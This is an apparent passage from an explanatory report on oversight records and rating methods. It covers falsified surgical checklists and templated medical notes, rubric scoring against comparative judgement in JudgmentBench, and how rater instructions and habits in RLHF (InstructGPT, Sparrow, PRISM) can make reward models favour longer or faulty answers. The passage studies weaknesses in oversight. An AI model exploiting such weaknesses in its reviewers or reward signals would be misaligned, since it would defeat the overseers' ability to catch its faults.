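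Many skipped checks don't show up in the records. In Copenhagen, nine of 45 operations had no sign-out on video, but the nurses recorded one in 42 of the 45. At least six of those nine operations therefore had a sign-out on record that never took place.

A loose definition of compliance can also hide missed checks. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected hospitals' own records for 8,622 operations. Teams had completed at least one item of the sign-out in 86% of them, but every item in only 71%. Emergencies made up 45% of the operations in which the team used no part of the checklist, compared with 18% of those in which it used all three parts. So teams are more likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when they are in a hurry and may forget things.

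### Notes that start out normal

In a doctor's electronic notes, one click can insert a template list of normal findings, such as clear lungs and a soft abdomen, and the doctor then changes whatever was abnormal. American payment rules also gave doctors a reason to keep the full list, because from 1995 they tied fees to how much the doctor documented.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, tested such notes against what doctors did. Observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations, recorded the conversations and noted every step of the physical examination. The doctors thought that the researchers were studying how they spent their time. (There were originally twelve, but three withdrew their data when they learned the real purpose.)

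In their notes, doctors typically reported asking about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestive system. The recordings typically supported five. Overall, observers confirmed 38.5% of the systems doctors reported asking about. Much of the gap came from one stock phrase, used to report that all other systems were negative. Without that phrase, observers confirmed 54.2%. For physical examinations, they confirmed 53.2% of the systems for which the notes described something an observer could have seen.

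The false entries were not random. This table shows how often a documented examination had no support from the observers:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 85% | 11% | 33% |
| Abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms | 82% | 18% | 5% |

Doctors nearly always examined the part of the body the patient had complained about and left the template's entries for the rest unchanged. The care may have been good, since a person with stomach pain rarely needs an ear examination. But a colleague who later reads that the patient's ears were normal can't tell that nobody examined them.

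The study covered only nine doctors from one training programme, and it couldn't isolate the effect of templates because the researchers didn't track which text the software had inserted. Most observers were students, who may have missed things that a doctor can notice at a glance. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they can't easily explain why false entries were so much more common for irrelevant parts of the body.

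A pre-filled "normal" makes approval even easier than a tick box does, because the doctor has to act only to remove it. An empty box at least shows that nobody has vouched for the item, but a pre-filled "normal" looks the same whether the doctor made the check or skipped it.

### Attempts to repair the checklist

Facey and colleagues propose several changes to the surgical checklist and its paperwork, though they did not test any of them. Hospitals could keep only the items that people tend to miss and those where a rare mistake would be serious. Each item should cover one action. Each pause should have its own page in the record, so that a nurse doesn't have to return to an earlier screen hours later. More radically, they suggest that hospitals stop recording compliance and that governments stop requiring them to report it. This would remove the reason for false ticks, but also any routine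 sign that a team had abandoned the checklist.

Relaunching the checklist with training has had mixed results. From 2010 to 2014, a programme in South Carolina offered hospitals seminars, team training and coaching. Singer, Berry and colleagues report in *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* that staff rated safety at their hospitals more highly afterwards. But observers found that teams completed at least 80% of the items in only about half of the operations they watched. Teams did better when the surgeon supported the checklist, although good teamwork could be a cause or a result of good checklist use, or both. Only 23 of the state's 65 surgical hospitals finished the active part of the programme, so it may also have demanded too much of many of them.

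The Swiss hospitals tried having staff watch colleagues use the checklist and give immediate feedback, and each hospital agreed to do at least 30 of these observations. This targets how people carry out the checks rather than how they fill in the form. But the published compliance figures come from the hospitals' own records, so they don't establish whether the feedback worked. Møller and colleagues also recommend training, and cite a 2024 study that linked good performance of the checklist to better patient outcomes. Their own study, like most recent work, provides better evidence of the problems than of how to fix them.

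### Using such records in oversight

A form can prompt people to do something, and it can record that they did it. The WHO checklist may well have improved care at the eight hospitals even though teams still missed many steps. In Copenhagen, the record would have looked good almost regardless of what the team did. An organisation should therefore not treat a high completion rate as evidence that its reviewers check an AI system's outputs, though the form may still prompt them to check even if its records are unreliable.

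Some improvements to the record are easy to make. Software can store the time of each tick, which would have exposed the final pauses that Canadian nurses recorded before the operation had begun. The stored time could not show that a later tick was true, and nurses who knew about it might wait before ticking. A form can also require something that the person learns by checking, such as the number of sponges, instead of "count complete". The person who fills it in should have seen the check and should be able to answer "no" without defending the answer. "Not done" should be a separate answer from "normal", and neither should be the default.

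None of this replaces watching some of the work. Observation is expensive, but it doesn't take many cases to expose records as poor as the ones above. Suppose that an item's tick is false in a share f of cases, and an observer watches n ticked cases chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one false tick is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 30% of the ticks are false, an observer who watches ten cases has a 97% chance of finding at least one false tick. If only 5% are false, the chance falls to 40%, and the observer would need to watch 59 cases to reach 95%. People may behave better while someone is watching, so finding no false ticks is less informative than finding some. Reading is also harder to observe than counting sponges. A person who scrolls through an AI's answer may or may not be checking it, and the surest way to find out is to include some answers with known faults.

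## Do criterion-by-criterion scores separate good work from bad?

Most items on a surgical checklist record whether something happened, which can be checked against video. With a rubric, raters often judge how good a piece of work is on each criterion, and the scores are then added up. Even if a rater reads everything and scores every criterion honestly, the total may barely distinguish good work from bad. The rater's sensitivity (d′) would then be low without any rubber-stamping.

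### From criteria to a total

On a typical rubric, each criterion carries a number of points, and the total is

T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if a criterion applies to the work and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points. Criteria that describe faults, such as an invented citation, have a negative w. The gap between two pieces of work, A and B, is

T(A) − T(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

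where a and b are their scores on each criterion. A criterion on which both score the same adds nothing to the gap, however many points it carries.

The choice of weights matters most near the pass mark. Homer, Fuller, Hallam and colleagues (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a final-year medical exam with simpler weights that ignored how important each item was. This changed whether a student had to sit further tests in only eight cases (3%), but that number is equivalent to about 30% of the students close to the pass mark.

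A total score reveals less when nearly everyone gets the same score on most items. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* describes a checklist whose developers dropped two items, one for each glove, because every participant completed them. That makes sense for a test meant to rank trainees, but it would be a mistake on a form meant to protect patients, which has to catch the rare surgeon without gloves. Oversight forms therefore need some items that nearly everyone passes, even though those items do little to separate the people who pass them. In *Mind the gap*, a study of two bedside procedures at an American hospital, 94% and 79% of trainee doctors performed every item on the checklist, but only 79% and 48% also reached the required standard on an overall rating.

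A second loss occurs when one overall impression colours the score on every criterion. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Thorndike described it in 1920. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), evaluators scored ten AI platforms on nine criteria. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of items rises and falls together, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. If the criteria vary equally, alpha depends on the number of criteria n and the average correlation r between them:

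α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

An alpha of 0.98 across nine criteria means that scores on any two criteria correlate at about .84 on average. The evaluators concluded that they had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

High correlations don't prove a halo, though, because a good product may be good at many things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tried to separate the halo from real differences in ability, but its estimates depended on the calibration. For the same human raters, the estimated halo ran from .00 to .26 under one calibration and from .36 to .59 under another.

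A halo effect hides where the work failed, though it doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking, since the total still reflects the rater's overall impression. A rater who likes a fluent legal memo may rubber-stamp its accuracy, giving it full marks without checking the citations. A common precaution is to judge one criterion at a time, as the AI judges do in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). This adds little work for a machine, but a person might have to reread the memo for each criterion.

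Rubrics also miss any quality they don't list. A systematic review, *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies*, found that many checklists for grading trainees left out important safety steps such as handwashing, so a trainee can skip those steps and still get full marks.

### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

The alternative to scoring is comparative judgement, which means picking the better of two pieces of work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *JudgmentBench*, using 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey and included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and outlining a reply brief. Legal experts had written a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

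An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the legal work. The researchers told it to write excellent, good and intermediate answers, with each level applying to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task so that the results wouldn't depend on a single answer.

Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. With the rubric, they scored one answer from each level. With comparative judgement, they saw the three possible pairs and had to choose a winner in each, even if it felt "like a coin toss". Altogether, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

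The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation and a win rate. For the rank correlation, they pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task to rank the three levels, then compared that ranking with the intended one. A perfect match scores 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, a complete reversal gives −1, and random orders average zero. The win rate is the share of individual pairs in which a lawyer chose the answer intended to be better, or gave it the higher score, with tied scores counting as half.

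| | Rubric | Comparative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, average of 30 tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Comparative judgement did better on both measures, but the difference looks much larger in the rank correlation because pooling magnifies a small advantage. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If every choice has a 66.9% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right only 64% of the time. An organisation that has 17 lawyers to compare two memos can use the correlations, but most overseers have one reviewer per item, so the win rate is more relevant to them.

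Signal detection theory can turn the win rates into rough values of d′. If the better and worse answers arouse impressions that follow bell curves with the same spread, then

d′ = √2 × z(win rate)

which gives about 0.62 for comparative judgement and 0.15 for the rubrics. Both are far below the 2.12 of the careful reviewer in the earlier examples, partly because Yang and colleagues deliberately made the levels hard to tell apart.

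To see where the rubrics lost information, the researchers compared the points that answers at different levels had earned on each criterion.

| | Better answer scored more | Same score | Better answer scored less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good against intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent against intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

About three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. When scores on a criterion did differ, the better answer scored higher only 53% to 57% of the time. If those differences had consistently favoured the better answer, the totals would have ranked the answers well despite the ties.

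A halo effect is an unlikely explanation for this. If the lawyers' overall impressions had influenced their scores on every criterion, the rubric totals should have followed those impressions, which the comparisons suggest were fairly reliable. An impression of one answer seen alone may be less reliable. The choice of criteria is a more plausible cause. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of them matched one of the six qualities. Most of those matched completeness, but two memos can cover the same points and still differ a great deal in depth or nuance.

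At all three levels, the lawyers' scores were spread across the available points, with no general crowding at the top, so the lawyers were not simply marking generously. There was no pass mark, so nobody approved or rejected anything. *JudgmentBench* is therefore evidence that these rubrics only weakly separated good work from bad, but it doesn't show that rubrics inflate approval. If an organisation set a pass mark on such totals, good and bad work would pass at similar rates wherever the mark was set.

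AI judges had the same difficulty. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tried did better with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4's difficulty was mostly due to deductions. It awarded more points to better answers, with averages of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 for the three levels, but it also deducted more from them (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. Removing the deductions made little difference to the human scores.

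### Were the lawyers judging quality or length?

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the intended better answer was also the longer one. The lawyers can't have judged by length alone, or they would have done far better than 66.9%. But a median of 1.92 minutes is not much time to compare two long legal documents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer may partly explain the speed.

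To test this, they asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than its rival. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split these figures into L, the part associated with length, and Q, everything else:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

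Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%. With length balanced, the win rate would be 57.0%, and a majority of 17 lawyers would be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%.

That 57.0% is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the follow-up used a different mix of pairs and nobody rescored the lengthened answers with the rubrics. Longer answers may also score higher on rubrics, since they have more chances to cover a listed point. The calculation also treats length as separate from quality, but a longer legal analysis may well be better because it deals with more exceptions. Comparative judgement therefore seems to have been at least as good as these rubrics and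 much faster, though its advantage in accuracy could be small once length is equal.

The answers were labelled by the level of quality the researchers had asked for, and it isn't certain that they matched their labels. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67. But GPT-5.4 was also comparing answers, so its preferences could share any biases in the lawyers' comparisons. If the three levels differed mainly in length and polish, the answers deserved the similar scores they received under the rubrics.

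The results by experience give this worry some support. Lawyers with three years' experience or less picked the intended winner 74.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. One would expect the veterans to be better at recognising good legal work. But the junior group had only three lawyers and the senior group seven, so the difference may be due to chance.

The study also tested only one set of rubrics. Scoring depth or judgement directly might have worked better, and Yang and colleagues have published their data so that others can try other criteria.

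### Checklists against expert examiners

Medical schools have compared itemised and overall scores for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates perform a different task at each of a series of stations, such as examining a patient. An examiner ticks items on a checklist, gives an overall rating, or does both.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with overall ratings by testing 53 trainee surgeons, who performed simulated operations at eight stations. Two surgeon examiners marked each station. One completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating. Consistency across stations, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was .79 for the checklists, .85 for the overall ratings given alone and .89 for those given after a checklist. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training.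 Adding the overall rating from the same examiner raised this to 71%.

Completing a checklist first did not make the examiners' overall ratings significantly better or worse. In the Dutch auditing experiment, by contrast, a disclosure checklist made auditors more lenient. This may be because the surgeons' checklist was about the performance they were rating, while the auditors' checklist was about something else.

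Later work has been kinder to checklists. Homer and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Ilgen and colleagues, which covered 45 studies of simulated medical tasks. Its averages were as follows:

| | Checklists | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | .81 | .78 |
| Consistency across items | .66 | .92 |
| Consistency across stations | .69 | .80 |

Overall ratings often consist of several broad scales instead of a single grade, and their large advantage in consistency across items is ambiguous because a halo effect would also produce it. Consistency across stations is better evidence, since candidates usually meet a new examiner at each station and one examiner's impression can't carry over to the next. On average, checklist scores and overall ratings had a correlation of .76, so they mostly put candidates in a similar order. The correlation varied a lot, though, and was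 only .19 among 144 trainees in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*.

Wood and Pugh (2019) challenged the belief that checklists can't detect growing expertise. They analysed 27 stations taken by trainees in their first to fourth years. Only one station had overall ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not, and at 13 the two rose equally. *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996) found that a single overall rating was as reliable as a detailed checklist, and that the two correlated similarly with a written test. If the two methods are equally good, the single rating has the advantage of taking less work.

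For oversight, the direction of the errors matters as much as the correlation. In *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011) examined videos of 34 junior doctors inserting a catheter into a large vein on a simulator. Eleven scored over 80% on both checklists, yet the evaluators' overall ratings classed them as incompetent. Checklist scores rose with technical ability but fell slightly with safety, as Ma (2014) also reports in *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization*.

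Adding up points makes it easy to pass work that contains a dangerous error. Suppose a 20-item checklist gives one point per item and the pass mark is 16. A doctor who contaminates the needle but does everything else correctly scores 19 and passes. Giving that item more weight would help, but for a dangerous error it is simpler to fail anyone who makes it, whatever their total.

Checklists can be harsher than examiners as well as more lenient. In *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015) describe a station where 26 of 230 students passed the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner, while nine failed the checklist despite a clear pass. They suggest that a pattern like this often arises when the checklist leaves out something like safe practice or professional behaviour. But all 26 had a borderline grade, and the seven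 students whom examiners clearly failed also failed the checklist. At another station, 25 students failed the checklist despite a clear pass from the examiner, and eight passed it without one.

These comparisons treat the expert's overall view as the standard, or nearly so, and experts can be wrong. Pell and colleagues see the disagreements as a reason to keep both scores, because a gap may point to a badly designed checklist or a poorly trained examiner. An organisation could also ask its raters for an overall verdict and review the cases where it contradicts the rubric total.

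### What rubrics protect against

Comparative judgement records little about why one piece of work was preferred. If a lawyer prefers memo B, nobody can tell from the choice whether memo A had missed a deadline or was just dull. A rubric shows which criteria the work failed, so somebody else can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of methods for evaluating AI, argues that explicit criteria make evaluations easier to interpret and harder to distort. Yang and colleagues also think that rubrics may remain useful for diagnosis even where they rank work poorly. However, the record is only as good as the scoring, and under a strong halo effect the criterion scores would only repeat the rater's overall impression.

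Explicit criteria may also leave less room for prejudice. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, asked American teachers to grade one of two versions of a short story about a second-grader's weekend. The versions differed only in the name of the writer's brother, Dashawn or Connor, which was chosen to suggest a Black or a white author.

The 1,549 teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no definition of grade level. About 35% rated the "Connor" version at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the "Dashawn" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding. They then rated it with a four-point rubric about how well the writer recounted an event. About 37% gave each version one of the rubric's top two ratings, and the gap disappeared.

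Quinn points out several limits in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. The scales had different numbers of points, which may have affected how much bias showed up. The teachers were not grading their own students, about whom they might have stronger opinions. Teachers always used the rubric second, so some may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer or thought harder the second time.

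In signal detection terms, the vague scale let teachers apply a different threshold to each author, and the rubric seems to have evened out those thresholds. The experiment can't show whether the rubric made teachers better at recognising good writing, because it used only one story. Teachers using the rubric also answered a much narrower question than those using the grade-level scale. Narrowing the question may have removed the bias, but it also causes rubrics to miss things. An organisation grading people might reasonably accept some loss of sensitivity in exchange for equal treatment. AI-generated work usually has no author to treat unfairly, although raters might still be prejudiced against the people the work is about.

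### When both answers are bad

Comparative judgement only ranks items, so it cannot show that every item is unacceptable. In the earlier restaurant example, an overseer comparing two restaurants that were both over budget would still have to pick one.

The mathematics has the same gap. Yang and colleagues turned the lawyers' choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength θ:

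chance of choosing A over B = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change the chance that either is chosen. Three superb memos and three terrible ones would therefore produce the same pattern of choices if the differences in strength within each set were the same. This doesn't matter for a league table or when developers use paired choices as training data, but it matters to an overseer, who has to decide whether to let the work through.

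One way around this is to include a benchmark, a piece of work that experts have agreed is only just acceptable, and ask whether each new item is better. The reviewer still makes a comparison, but the answer now bears on approval. This also brings back a threshold, so reviewers may lean toward approval, for instance if choosing the benchmark means sending the work back. A benchmark wouldn't solve the catheter problem either. A memo could be better than the benchmark in almost every way and still cite a case that doesn't exist, so the reviewer would need a separate question about faults that other strengths can't offset.

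## How do rating instructions shape the human feedback that trains AI?

When a rater misjudges an AI's answer during training, the mistake can affect more than that answer, because developers use the ratings to build a reward model, which then scores many new answers that no person reads. What raters see on their screens and what they are instructed to value can therefore change how the finished AI behaves.

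### From the rater's screen to the trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, starting from GPT-3, a model that predicts text. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts such as "Write a story about a wise frog". The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

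The contractors then rated answers. On one screen, they scored a single answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On the next, they ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, with ties allowed. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

Only the rankings trained the reward model. It gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts these numbers until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible:

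chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward r in place of the strength θ. If raters prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

In the last step, the main model answered about 31,000 further prompts, several times each. The reward model scored every answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the main model's earlier version. No rater took part in this step, so the main model could learn to avoid a fault only if the reward model gave lower scores to answers that had it.

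The rankings, like the lawyers' choices between memos, determine only the differences between rewards. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to make the contractors' own answers average zero.

### Three sets of instructions from 2022

In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left most of the judgement to their crowdworkers. DeepMind's paper on its chatbot Sparrow, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), describes a rating system built around 23 specific rules.

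| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Rank four to nine answers | Choose between two answers | Choose the best of several answers; separately, judge whether a conversation broke a rule |
| Guidance | Definitions and priorities | Mostly the raters' own intuitions | Short rules that make sense on their own |
| Undecided raters | Could tie answers; training ignored ties | Could express a weak preference; training ignored the weakest | Could answer "unsure" about a rule; the analysis ignored these answers |
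| Agreement | 73% between raters | 63% between raters and researchers | 67% between raters choosing from three answers |

(The agreement figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which instructions worked best.)

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a helpful answer does what the user meant to ask for, a truthful one doesn't mislead, and a harmless one doesn't hurt people, property or institutions. When these qualities conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first while producing the training data. In the final evaluations, raters instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities the researchers said they really cared about. The researchers left for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse a request.

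A careful rater could have ranked a harmful answer at the top simply by following the training instructions, and the reward model would then have learned to favour that answer. This isn't rubber-stamping, since the rater may have read every word, and more diligence would not have prevented it.

A "yes" meant a fault on nearly all the yes-or-no questions that raters answered about InstructGPT's outputs. A tendency to answer "yes" would therefore have produced false objections, while a rater who answered "no" to every question would have approved the output. Either habit would have distorted OpenAI's evaluation of the model more than the model itself, because OpenAI didn't train the reward model on the raters' answers to these questions.

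Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers loose instructions, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for them. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. They were told that "lying isn't helpful", but the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links, although they could have checked a link by clicking it.

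The reward model seems to have learned the crowdworkers' preferences, including some that the researchers didn't share. For helpfulness, it predicted the crowdworkers' choices about 72% of the time, while the researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time. These figures come from different sets of comparisons, so the gap is only suggestive. Early in the project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could have had a large effect.

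### Asking about one rule at a time

Sparrow's raters saw a rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. Raters who have spent a whole conversation trying to cause a violation may be keen to report one, which would bias them against approval.

In another task, raters chose the best of several replies without checking them against the rules. When DeepMind trained a version of the chatbot on these choices alone, people preferred its replies much more often, but it broke more rules. The researchers note that many of these raters had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing. Raters can compare replies carefully and still reward a fault that their instructions never mentioned.

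DeepMind also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. The team collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 for the general rule.

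Specific questions made raters more consistent with each other, but raters also agree when they miss the same fault. Specific rules, like rubrics, also leave gaps. Among 566 conversations in which raters had aimed at the general rule, at least 19 contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. A rating form could ask the specific questions first and end with a general one to catch what they miss.

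The Sparrow comparison varied the question put to raters but didn't count how many faulty replies they approved. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues varied the form and counted approved errors, but nobody trained a model on the results. Researchers could settle the matter for RLHF by giving raters different forms for the same planted faults, then training a reward model on each set of ratings.

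### What an approval habit would do to the reward

Sparrow's rule question resembles an approval form because the rater says whether the chatbot followed or broke the rule. Raters also said whether each reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. A "yes" to either of these questions counted in the reply's favour, and the answers helped train the reward model. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, could have biased these answers, though DeepMind did not test for it.

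The effect on a reward model depends on which answers raters approve too easily. Suppose that raters accept or reject one answer at a time, and that the reward model learns the log-odds of acceptance. If raters accept a kind of answer with probability p, its reward is

r = ln(p / (1 − p))

The figures below are made up for illustration. The first row shows careful raters, who accept 95% of sound answers and 60% of faulty ones. In the other rows, raters accept 80% of faulty answers, for three different reasons.

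| | Sound answers accepted | Faulty answers accepted | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 95% | 60% | 2.5 |
| Raters overlook more faults | 95% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Raters need more evidence to reject anything | 98% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Raters approve half the answers unread | 97.5% | 80% | 2.3 |

Overlooking faults does the most damage. Raters who only become more reluctant to object also accept more sound answers, so the rewards for sound and faulty answers both rise and the gap between them stays about the same. Approving random answers without reading them also does less damage. Careful raters reject 40% of faulty answers and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of eight to one, and skipping answers at random doesn't change that ratio. As long as raters still read some answers, the gap never falls below the logarithm of 8, about 2.1. But rejections become rarer, so the reward model needs more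 ratings to learn the difference.

A smaller gap matters most when a fault comes with something that raters like. Suppose the developers add a second reward for helpfulness, and an answer with an invented fact earns 2 points more on it than a sound but cautious answer. With a gap of 2.5, the sound answer still scores half a point higher overall, but with a gap of 1.6, the answer with the invented fact scores 0.4 higher.

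Real systems can differ from this description. Sparrow's rule model used the probability that a reply followed the rules instead of the log-odds, and the researchers rescaled the rule and preference rewards before adding them. Rescaling could undo some of the shrinkage, but not restore information the raters hadn't provided.

### Careless choices between two answers

Raters who choose between two responses can't simply approve one response on its own. A careless rater still has to pick one of the two, and may do so at random or based on position or length.

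Random choices weaken the training signal. If attentive raters choose the better answer 75% of the time and half of all choices become random, raters choose the better answer 62.5% of the time overall, and the reward gap between the two answers falls from 1.1 to 0.5. This loss is much larger than in the accept-or-reject example, because a random choice favours the worse answer as often as the better one.

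Choosing by position has much the same effect if software shuffles the order of the answers. Length is harder to deal with, because it belongs to the answer itself. Suppose that two answers are equally good and that half of the choices simply go to the longer one. The other half split evenly, so the longer answer wins 75% of the time, and the reward model learns to pay 1.1 points for length. (In *JudgmentBench*, even experienced lawyers seem to have relied partly on length.)

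Adding raters reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a habit the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this argument to raters under strain. If working conditions bias many raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the bias, the reward model learns it, and further training can amplify it. They propose this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and haven't measured the effect.

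### The same rater, two different scores

These calculations assume that attentive raters have a settled view of each answer, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms.

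In PRISM, people talk to AI models and score the replies. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello", a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a score of 89, and later 15, to the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater probably had no real preference in 25 of these, often because the exchange was a greeting or a thank-you with nothing to evaluate.

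It is less clear how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, about 20%, had inconsistent scores. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and only 44 of those came from the same AI model. A rater who scores two different replies differently may prefer one of them. The researchers also examined only the inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases don't show how often identical replies get inconsistent scores.

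In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the harm of 150 prompts that someone might send to an AI, rather than the AI's answers. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children. Nobody saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that were the same request in different words.

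Raters scored three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored the two versions at 100 and 0. The average score for that pair also changed with the wording, from 79.6 for one version to 64.7 for the other. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, individual raters gave inconsistent scores almost as often, but the averages were only about one point apart. Averaging across raters therefore evened out individual inconsistency in the software pair but did not remove the effect of wording in the reactor pair. Three pairs are too few to show which result is typical.

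### Are inconsistent raters lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the raters scored as inconsistent from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. It also raises average harm ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale, because those raters saw less harm in the prompts.

Both figures look too high for what they are meant to measure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote, first from everyone, then from the more consistent half, then from the less consistent half. The verdict differed from the whole group's on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 prompts when only the less consistent half voted. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts, although only the first shows the effect of removing the less consistent raters.

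The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' averages. The whole group's average lies midway between them, so removing the inconsistent half should raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

Some verdicts would also change if half the raters left at random. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. If raters are evenly split on a prompt, the majority verdict of five raters is down to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when a random half leaves, so we can't tell how much of the 11% is due to inconsistency.

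There is a further problem with the measure itself. It isn't based on repeated or reworded prompts, but on how widely a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance within a theme ÷ variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives mild prompts 20 and severe ones 80 on every theme would have an inconsistency close to 1, because their scores vary about as much within each theme as in a random set. A rater who gives every prompt about animals 80 and every prompt about privacy 20, however severe, would count as perfectly consistent, because their scores don't vary within either theme. Some of the "consistent" raters may therefore have reacted to an alarming topic instead of reading the request closely, which would also help explain their higher scores.

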